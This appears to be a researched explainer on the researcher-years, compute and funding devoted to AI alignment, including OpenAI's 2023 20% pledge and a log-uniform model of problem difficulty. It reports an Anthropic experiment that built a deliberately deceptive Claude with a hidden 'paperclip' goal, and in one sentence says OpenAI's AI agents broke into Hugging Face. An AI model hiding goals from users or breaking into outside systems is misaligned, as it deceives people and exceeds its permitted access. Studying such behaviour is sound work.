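# How much researcher effort and compute it takes to align advanced AI, and what became of OpenAI's 20% pledge

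## What does alignment work consume?

AI alignment is the field that works on getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers and users intend. Much of the work on the most advanced systems happens at the companies that build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. It takes people, computing power and time that the companies could otherwise use to make their systems more capable or to serve customers. Researchers disagree about how much of each alignment needs. The question gained wide public attention in July 2023, when OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at most intellectual work.

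### Alignment, capabilities and safety

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and on checking that they do. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project at Anthropic in which research scientist Evan Hubinger set out to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude. The model's public goal would be to give helpful and harmless answers, while its private goal, hidden from users, would be to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then test whether the deception survived the usual training methods. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, pointed out that it would be just as interesting if ordinary training always removed it. Hubinger agreed, but said the deception might vanish only because the team hadn't tried hard enough to produce it. Alignment experiments use chips and weeks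 of skilled work, and a reassuring result is often still hard to interpret.

Capabilities research tries to make AI systems do more, or do the same things with fewer resources. For example, a team is doing capabilities research when it trains several small models on different mixtures of text and code to find out which mixture produces the model that is best at programming.

Companies usually report safety work, a wider category than alignment research that also includes security, testing, monitoring and the prevention of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* separates human misuse, such as an AI-written phishing attack, from misaligned AI, where the fault lies in the system's own behaviour. A filter that blocks requests for phishing emails is therefore safety work, but it doesn't show whether the model behind it would pursue a goal of its own. Company structure makes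 the two categories even harder to separate. Anthropic lists an alignment team, an interpretability team that studies how models work internally, a "red team" that examines models' implications for cybersecurity and biosecurity, and a group that studies effects on society. A count of its "safety researchers" could cover only the alignment team or all four.

Some work is both alignment and capabilities research. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Hired workers judge a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their judgments, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. This made chat assistants less likely to give offensive or dangerous answers. It also made them far better at following instructions, so a company with no interest in safety would have had good reason to pay for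 it. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for governments and others who fund alignment, says that alignment work matters commercially as well as for safety, and advises public-interest funders to pick out the part that reduces accidents or misuse.

Anyone who adds up safety spending has to decide whether RLHF counts as safety or capabilities work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish how they use their compute, and they would count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic used a milder rule for figures it released in September 2026. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, compute that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. Both rules make the safety figure smaller, and a company that wanted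 a larger one could apply the opposite rule to the same experiments.

### Research, overhead and delay

If an alignment method also works on later models, a company only has to do the research to find it once. But a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

Applying an alignment method adds overhead for each new model, and sometimes for each use of the model. For example, OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, according to an August report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). (This figure is unrelated to the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023.) Alignment can also make a product less useful. When Anthropic had Claude search for ways to repair alignment failures in other models in 2026, it ruled out methods that damaged those models' general abilities because, it said, safety training can make a model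 refuse more tasks. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, lost performance or delay of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one.

AI companies lose time when they pause or postpone training. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in the same month that it disclosed the monitoring overhead. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 revealed that the company had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A pause need not use up any chips or staff time, since the company can use both for other work, but it delays revenue and lets competitors gain ground, and neither effect appears in a safety budget.

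Research effort, overhead and delay can partly be traded for one another. More research may produce methods with a lower overhead, and a delay gives researchers time to find them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to study one such trade-off. A company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. Taking extra safety compute from customers does not delay new capabilities, but taking it from capability research does, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each one arrives. The three-way split is a simplification, since work such as RLHF belongs to more than one category, and Gan's finding that a company loses little by committing compute early does not hold if safety work also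 advances capability.

### Counting people

The usual unit of human effort is the researcher-year, one person working full time for a year. If 20 people work on alignment full time and ten work on it half time, the group has 25 full-time equivalents and supplies 100 researcher-years over four years.

The unit is crude because it counts a new graduate the same as the person who invented the method, and there is no agreed rule on whether to include the engineers who keep the experiments running. It also leaves out work done by AI agents, which hardly existed a few years ago. The Business Times reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

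The number of researchers also can't substitute for a measure of compute. As Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is of little use without researchers to come up with experiments worth running. The balance varies by type of work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's warning that compute is an imperfect measure of its safety effort because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

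### Counting compute

"Compute" is the industry's word for computing power, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* defines as the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they draw. People measure it in several units, including power capacity, number of chips and money spent. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, converts that to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick for newer and older chips. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented compute in 2025.

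The first two figures measure the machines available on one day, and the third measures a year's use. Converting them to chip-hours makes them comparable. At $2 per H100-hour, $16 billion buys 8 billion chip-hours, or about 900,000 chips running continuously for the year. That is roughly consistent with a fleet that grew from around 400,000 chips to 1.7 million during 2025.

For a single training run, researchers often count the arithmetic itself, in floating-point operations, each one an addition or a multiplication. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, another Epoch AI publication, turn operations into money like this:

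cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, starts at a training run of 10^25 operations. An H100 chip can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At 25% utilisation, meaning that the chip reaches a quarter of its peak speed in practice, the run needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 each. Denain and Wu allow utilisation to range from 15% to 35% and prices from $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so the same run could cost from about $12 million to about $56 million.

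When the cluster's size is better known than the number of operations, one can estimate the cost by multiplying chips by hours by hourly price. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and a price of $2 per chip-hour, the cost is about $400 million.

The choice of unit can change how large an alignment effort looks. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, because jobs fail, researchers stop to find bugs, and machines wait between runs. A team that spends a tenth of the compute budget on experiments may therefore do less than a tenth of the computation. The price of a chip-hour also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so a safety budget fixed in dollars would have bought fewer chip-hours.

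### Where a company's compute goes

An AI company uses its compute mainly to serve customers and to do research, which includes experiments and training. The evidence suggests that most research compute does not go into training the models the company sells.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on serving customers and about $5 billion on research and training. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion (9.6%, according to Denain and Wu) went into the final training runs that directly produced released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, artificially generated training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

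These are estimates from incomplete accounts. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. The documents also list $1 billion of research compute as one year's part of a cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If it meant three, the research total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%, which is only a small change. Data from two smaller Chinese companies give the estimates some support. Using documents the companies published before listing their shares, Denain and Wu calculated that final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, with wide margins of error for both.

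Within the research budget, a safety team that wants more compute therefore competes mainly with the capabilities teams' experiments. The final training run accounts for only a small part of the competing demand.

The split of compute between customers and research also changes over time. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after putting more into research the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic shifted towards research, spending at most 44% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, according to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

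A "share of compute" means little unless the reader knows what total it refers to. A company with 100 units of compute might use 50 to serve customers, 45 for experiments and other research, and 5 for final training runs. If alignment research gets 5 of the 45, its share is 5% of all compute but about 11% of the compute for experiments and other research.

| Total chosen for comparison | Units | The 5 alignment units as a share |
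|---|---|---|
| All compute | 100 | 5% |
| Research compute | 50 | 10% |
| Research compute without final runs | 45 | 11% |
| Final training runs | 5 | 100% |

A critic could truthfully say that alignment gets only a twentieth of this company's compute, and the company could truthfully reply that alignment uses as much compute as the final training of all its models. If the company moves 25 units from customers to capabilities research, alignment's share of research compute falls from 10% to under 7%, even though the amount of compute it gets stays the same.

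Growth has a stronger effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the imaginary company grew fourfold in a year and kept alignment at 5 units, alignment's share of compute would drop from 5% to 1.25%. It therefore matters whether a company promises a share of the compute it has at the time or of the compute it will have later.

The share of Anthropic's compute that goes to safety depends on which total is used. By the company's own figures, safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026, and about 12% of the part used for research that AI carried out itself. Neither figure is a share of the company's total compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use made up at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year. If that proportion held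 in the sample week, the 6% would be roughly 4% of total compute, and alignment research would be only part of that.

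## How much effort and money goes into alignment now?

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, by one public estimate. Around 600 did technical research, which includes alignment and related subjects such as security and model testing. The other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022, the same analyst had estimated 300 people in technical research and 100 in the other group. Spending is harder to total because much of it happens inside AI companies that publish little about how they allocate their money.

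### Counting people

The analyst found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then made an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents at each one from its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. The technical list has 70 organisations. Those still active have 604 or 620 people between them, depending on the version of the list, and range from one-person projects to the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50. The non-technical list has 45 organisations in one version and 49 in the other.

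A curve fitted to the technical data gives growth of 21% a year. That rate is less reliable than the totals, because the analyst assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers on the list, so the model also counts 30 in 2010, the year it was founded. The model puts the whole field at about 50 people in 2015, but a commenter who was around then remembered 30 at most. If the early numbers are too high, the field has grown faster than 21% a year.

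The comparison with 2022 probably overstates growth. The 2025 list includes organisations that the analyst had missed three years earlier, so better searching explains part of the doubling. Another commenter noticed that the estimates for past years had gone up with the new list, and inferred that the true 2025 figure might be 50 to 100% higher than published, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. But the analyst had also switched to the cruder model of past years, which raises the early figures by itself, so the inference is weaker than it looks.

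Other readers pointed out specific mistakes. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, said it had about 18 people rather than the 10 listed. The same researcher said that many academics work mainly on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The list also overcounted some groups. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appeared twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had 25 people on the non-technical list, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The list probably leaves out more people than it wrongly includes, at least on the technical side.

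The company entries look especially doubtful. The list counts 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The analyst meant to count only teams that work full time on technical safety, and conceded that the companies might have many more people who work on it part of the time. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, gives a much higher figure of about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Around 200 of them are at OpenAI, 13 times as many as on the other list, and two or three are at xAI. Hiring is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The larger count may include people who work on misuse and content filters, but Mentat points out that it has no stated definition. Even so, 373 people are only 3.4% of the four companies' 11,000 or more employees. That total includes staff outside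 research, so safety's share of the research staff could be a good deal higher.

At 21% growth a year, the technical total would reach about 750 by late 2026. The growth curve behind this projection is doubtful, and a fresh count could easily be well above 750.

### Conference papers

Published papers are a more consistent record. A project released in 2026 used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. The model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. That share rose every year after 2021.

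| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. Safety's share has been similar at all three conferences, so this shouldn't change the overall share much.

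The team released its instructions to the classifier and the classifier's reasoning for each paper, but its summary of the results gives no measured error rate and describes the border between safety and the neighbouring classes as fuzzy. Even if all nine papers labelled as safety in 2019 were mislabelled, the classifier would have wrongly labelled only 0.3% of the papers it classified that year as safety. At the same rate, about 40 of the 999 safety papers in 2026 would be mislabelled, so random mislabelling can't explain the rise. A growing number of borderline papers could explain some of it, as could authors now using safety language to describe work they would have done anyway.

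The team also searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had one, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text the team could retrieve. The search missed perhaps 10% of affiliations, far too few to reverse the trend. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, whom the headcount largely leaves out.

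One reader of the safety headcount compared its 21% growth rate with OpenAI's expansion from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and guessed that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If that guess is right, safety researchers are a shrinking share of all AI researchers. Yet safety's share of conference papers rose eightfold between 2022 and 2026. These could both be true if many university researchers have moved into safety while the companies have hired mostly for capabilities and published little of that work.

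### What the companies publish

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure the companies' priorities from their publications. Finke sampled 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts only in 2023. Gemini, a Google model, estimated the probability that each piece was about safety, based on its title. Finke rounded each probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety pieces changed over time.

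OpenAI's safety share rose. Google DeepMind's also rose slightly, though many of its papers were about applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's fell, which Finke called the biggest surprise in the data, since Anthropic has a reputation as the company most concerned with safety. Finke suggested that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally. But the data are too limited to rank the companies, because their 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, and a paper in an index isn't equivalent to a post on a company's front page.

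Anthropic's fall may not be real. A commenter on Finke's post pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program did not cover. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. Finke had also suggested that Anthropic's research might not have changed, and that the people who build products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, might just have begun to publish more.

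Commenters also raised a problem that a better program would not solve. AI companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, but they publish more freely on safety and on science that has little to do with language models. Google DeepMind does a lot of such science, which makes its published safety share look low compared with other companies'. Finke had assumed that successful capabilities results would be published after about six months, but a commenter replied that most never are. If that is right, a company could double its capabilities research without any visible change in its publications, and its published safety share is a very poor measure of how its researchers spend their time.

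### Public and charitable money

The UK's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60, so fewer than one application in 13 succeeded. The average grant was £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, and less if the fund kept some back for its second round, which was due to open in the summer.

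Some of the fund's money comes from the AI industry. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI among the backers, alongside charities and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Adding the fund to the companies' own safety budgets may therefore count some of the money twice. When it announced the grant, OpenAI said that no single organisation could make sure advanced AI was safe, and that it wanted to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies.

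The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, could become a much larger funder. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI founder and the foundation's head of AI resilience, announced in 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The announcement has no breakdown, so alignment's share is unclear. Zaremba's reasoning suggests that the foundation means to spread its money widely. He wrote that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical alignment problem, and that the foundation now regards this as one part of a larger task.

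Of the four programmes, model safety is the closest to alignment, and it is new. In the job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the OpenAI Foundation defines the programme's subject as testing models independently, attacking them to find weaknesses, and researching how to interpret, align and control them. The foundation was still looking for the programme's "founding grantmaker" when it posted the advertisement.

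Until 2026 the foundation spent very little on safety. In 2024 it gave out a total of about $7.6 million, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That included $950,000 for research on aligning superintelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, and $1 million for an AI safety fund that has since disbanded. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Observer reports that $40.5 million went to community nonprofits that year, which leaves almost nothing for anything else. In about eight months of 2026, the foundation approved $1 billion of grants across all its causes, including medical research, and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026).

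Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been the main charitable funder of alignment research for years. The conference project found it in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, and found no other charitable funder in more than ten. It gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. OpenAI hired Redwood as an outside investigator after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

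Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, sees a weakness in this arrangement. If donors' wealth depends on the share prices of AI companies, so does the budget for independent scrutiny of those companies, and a fall in prices would cut that budget whether or not the models had become safer. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers charity of every kind, and safety research would get only some of it.

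### Grants against company spending

These grants are small compared with what a single AI company spends on research. Anthropic is a useful example because it has had to disclose its finances for its share listing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives about $11.9 billion a year.

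By comparison, the three sums described above total about $202 million. They are the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million in resilience grants, the $36 million Redwood grant, and the Alignment Project's £27 million, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's $7.5 million gift.

outside grants ÷ Anthropic's research compute = $202 million ÷ $11.9 billion ≈ 1.7%

Anthropic spends about $59 on research compute for every dollar in these grants. This comparison overstates the grants in some ways, because it treats them all as one year's money and counts the foundation's spending on pandemics, cybersecurity and young people as AI safety. If a quarter of the foundation's $130 million goes to model safety and all three sums are spent over two years, the grants come to about $52 million a year, or 0.4% of Anthropic's spending on research compute.

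Other omissions push the ratio up. The total leaves out the running costs of government institutes, university salaries and the rest of Coefficient Giving's grants, which together could be worth more than the three pots. But the company figure is also too low, because it leaves out salaries and all spending by OpenAI, Google and Meta. Compute was only $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). If every large developer were included, outside grants would probably still be at most a few per cent of the companies' research spending.

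Most of Anthropic's research compute goes to capabilities, but its safety work may still cost more than all three sources of grants combined. If the 6% safety share from its sample week in July 2026 applied to the whole $11.9 billion, safety would get roughly $700 million a year, over three times the $202 million in grants. This estimate assumes that the week was typical and that Anthropic's "AI research" covers the same activities as the category in Tom's Hardware's figures. That category also includes the company's everyday use of Claude, so the true amount is lower if everyday use is a big part of it. Even if it were only $350 million, Anthropic would be spending more on safety compute than outside researchers get from these grants for all their expenses, including salaries.

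Companies rarely publish figures like that weekly one. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's listing documents describe its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and do not disclose how the company decides the split between training, research and customers. OpenAI's 20% figure was a promise about future compute use. Companies announced shifts of compute and staff towards safety in 2026, but neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable measurement of what safety receives.

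### What counts as safety

The available measures put safety's share of AI work anywhere from about 3% to about 12%.

| What someone counted | Period | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at four AI companies | Undated | 3.4% |
| Anthropic's compute for AI research | One week, July 2026 | 6% |
| Papers accepted at major conferences | 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% |
| Generative AI papers on safety or reliability | January 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5% |

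The highest share comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which compared the research of five large AI companies with that of leading American universities. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. The conference project counts reliability separately from safety and divides by all machine learning papers, so its method would give a lower share even for the same papers.

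Estimates from a single dataset vary widely depending on which papers count as alignment work. Of the conference project's 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, the largest group, and 457 are on alignment training, the second largest. Much alignment training research also improves capabilities, as RLHF does, so Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities work. Removing the whole group would cut the safety total by about a fifth. Someone worried mainly about models that deceive their developers might count only the 320 papers on oversight, monitoring, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming, control, and deliberately misaligned test models. Those make up 0.6% of all the papers the conferences accepted in eight years.

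Funders also have difficulty separating alignment from capabilities work in individual projects. One of the Alignment Project's first 60 grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Their method follows a known probability distribution, so it might let developers predict what kind of model a training run will produce and steer it away from a misaligned one. The project will also test whether a change to the model's attention blocks makes training faster and improves performance. The AI Security Institute counts the full grant as alignment funding, but a classifier that read only the abstract of a resulting paper could reasonably file it under general capabilities.

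Paper counts can also miss a subject almost entirely. The conference project found only nine papers in eight years on control, the attempt to use AI systems safely even if they turn out to be misaligned, though Redwood Research, which specialises in it, had about ten full-time researchers in the 2025 headcount and has since received a grant as large as the entire Alignment Project. Much safety research comes out as preprints, reports and blog posts, which the conference totals leave out. The totals also give the same weight to a paper that a student wrote in a few months as to one that took a company team a year and thousands of chips.

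## How can one estimate the effort for a problem of unknown difficulty?

Nobody knows how many researcher-years it would take to align superintelligence, and reasonable guesses differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, used AI models to estimate roughly that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and that rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. Alignment might resemble either of them, or neither, so history doesn't narrow the range much.

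Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analyzed such problems in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His main result is that under such wide uncertainty, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of success.

### The value of a doubling

Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D. People solve it completely once they have put in D units of effort, and until then they have nothing. This model suits problems that people need to solve only once and can't easily compare with others, such as proving a theorem, rather than jobs like giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a fairly predictable cost.

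For someone with no idea of D, it makes more sense to give equal probabilities to equal multiples than to equal intervals. D is then as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 1 million, and far more likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 than between 1,000,000 and 1,001,000. This is a log-uniform distribution, which is flat on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt offers it only as an approximation. A person's real beliefs would probably form a smooth hump, but one that covers several orders of magnitude is nearly flat around the middle.

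If D lies somewhere between a lower limit A and an upper limit B, the chance of having solved the problem after effort E is the share of the logarithmic scale that E has covered:

chance of success by E = ln(E ÷ A) ÷ ln(B ÷ A)

Going from E to 2E raises the top of the fraction by ln 2, whatever E was. Each doubling within the range therefore adds ln 2 ÷ ln(B ÷ A). Differentiating the formula gives the value of one more unit of effort:

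added chance per unit of effort = 1 ÷ (E × ln(B ÷ A))

The extra unit is worth half as much when the total is twice as large.

Suppose that aligning superintelligence takes between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years. The upper limit is 10,000 times the lower one, so each doubling of effort adds ln(2) ÷ ln(10,000), or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success.

| Total effort (researcher-years) | Chance of success by then | Added by 100 more researcher-years | Chance that the next doubling succeeds if nothing has worked yet |
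|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 1.0 points | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 0.11 points | 10% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.011 points | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 0.0011 points | 30% |

The last column differs from a flat 7.5% because failure rules out lower values of D. If researchers would recognise a solution and have put in 100,000 researcher-years without finding one, D must be above 100,000, so all the probability is now spread over the rest of the range. The rising numbers are not in themselves encouraging, because they depend on the assumption that 10 million researcher-years are certain to be enough. If there is also a 50% chance that no amount of effort works, the four figures in that column become 3.8%, 4.3%, 5.0% and 6.0%.

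The limits are guesses, but the value of doubling the effort doesn't depend much on them. A doubling adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success if the range covers three orders of magnitude, and 5 if it covers six. The chance of having succeeded by a given point depends on the limits much more. If A were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the chance of success after 10,000 researcher-years would be zero instead of 25%. The model is therefore better for comparing uses of extra effort than for judging whether alignment is on track.

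### Why a single best guess misleads

Under the log-uniform range above, increasing the world's supply of alignment work from 90,000 to 110,000 researcher-years raises the chance of solving the problem by only 2.2 percentage points. Someone who relied on a single best guess of 100,000 would think the extra 20,000 decided the outcome. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) warns that people who work on AI risk sometimes overestimate in this way how likely their own community is to make the difference. The post recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one's contribution probably won't be decisive and making it anyway, because a small chance of solving such an important problem can justify the work.

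In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt added that a single guess can also mislead in the other direction. If the best guess were a million researcher-years, the same extra 20,000 would look useless, but it would still add 2.2 points because the problem might be easier than it seems.

### Do returns really diminish like this?

Some evidence for logarithmic returns comes from whole fields of research, where people work on many problems at once. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew steadily with time while the resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though other causes may contribute to it. But one study of contributors to scientific fields found a logarithmic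 pattern only in mature fields. New fields followed a square-root pattern, in which each doubling of effort raises output by 41%. Alignment is a young field, so the logarithmic model may understate what it gains from growth.

Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem could instead start from a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, and reach nearly the same formula. After effort E without success, the chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem is a constant divided by E.

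Some problems don't follow this pattern. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a back garden, where the cost of paying people to remove it is roughly proportional to the amount they take away. Alignment could include work of this kind. If every solution needed 50,000 researcher-years of routine testing, no smaller total could succeed, and doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 would not improve the chance of success. Conversely, a slow method that was sure to work would limit how much effort the problem could require. Nobody has such a method for superintelligence, except arguably not building it.

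### Easy worlds, hard worlds and those between

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario for how hard AI safety could be. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, people cannot control a system that is broadly more intelligent than they are, so they should not build one. Anthropic expects safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios.

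The table below combines these scenarios with the logarithmic model, using illustrative probabilities for three imaginary people. All three apply the earlier range of 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years only to the intermediate scenarios. They assume that the easy scenarios need no further effort and that the hard ones are hopeless.

| | Easy | Intermediate | Hopeless | Chance of success after 10,000 researcher-years | Added by the next doubling |
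|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 30% | 10% | 68% | 2.3 points |
| Undecided | 20% | 60% | 20% | 35% | 4.5 points |
| Pessimist | 5% | 25% | 70% | 11% | 1.9 points |

The optimist and the pessimist disagree completely about how likely things are to go well, but they put nearly the same value on more research. The undecided person values it about twice as much as either.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) offers a finer scale, based on which technique would be enough. At level 1, AI systems turn out safe without special effort. RLHF is enough at level 2, but at level 3 it must be supplemented with feedback from an AI. Levels 4 and 5 require ways for people to supervise work they can't check unaided, eventually with AI systems doing some of the research. At level 6 the supervisors also need interpretability tools, and at level 7 researchers must experiment on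 dangerous systems that they can still contain. At level 8 systems change too suddenly for experiments, so researchers need a theory in advance. At level 9 researchers would have to abandon deep learning, the basis of all the leading models, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

If all levels were equally likely and each took ten times as much effort as the one below, the difficulty would be log-uniform. Martin doesn't expect such even steps and suspects big jumps after levels 5 and 7. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, argues that the effort needed for progress rises ever faster towards the top of the scale. Someone who thinks alignment is an Apollo-sized problem might put 70% of their probability between 1 million and 10 million researcher-years and spread the other 30% evenly over the three orders of magnitude below. Doubling the effort from 10,000 to 20,000 would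 then add 3 points, while doubling it from 1 million to 2 million would add 21. A modest increase would be much less worthwhile than one large enough to reach the million mark.

Effort can still be useful in both easy and hopeless worlds, though. In an easy world, Anthropic thinks alignment work would bring forward the benefits of AI and reduce some of its smaller harms. In a hopeless world, the failure of good research would be evidence that governments and companies should stop developing advanced AI, but this only helps if people notice the failure. The 2024 follow-up warns that an inadequate technique may make a model look aligned while also making it more capable, in which case extra effort on that technique makes things worse.

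### One threshold, and effort of equal quality

The model's single threshold fits a problem that people must get right the first time. According to Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, some researchers have moved away from seeing alignment that way. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because new models improve gradually and none gives its developer a decisive advantage. If he is right, research has some value even when it doesn't reach the threshold.

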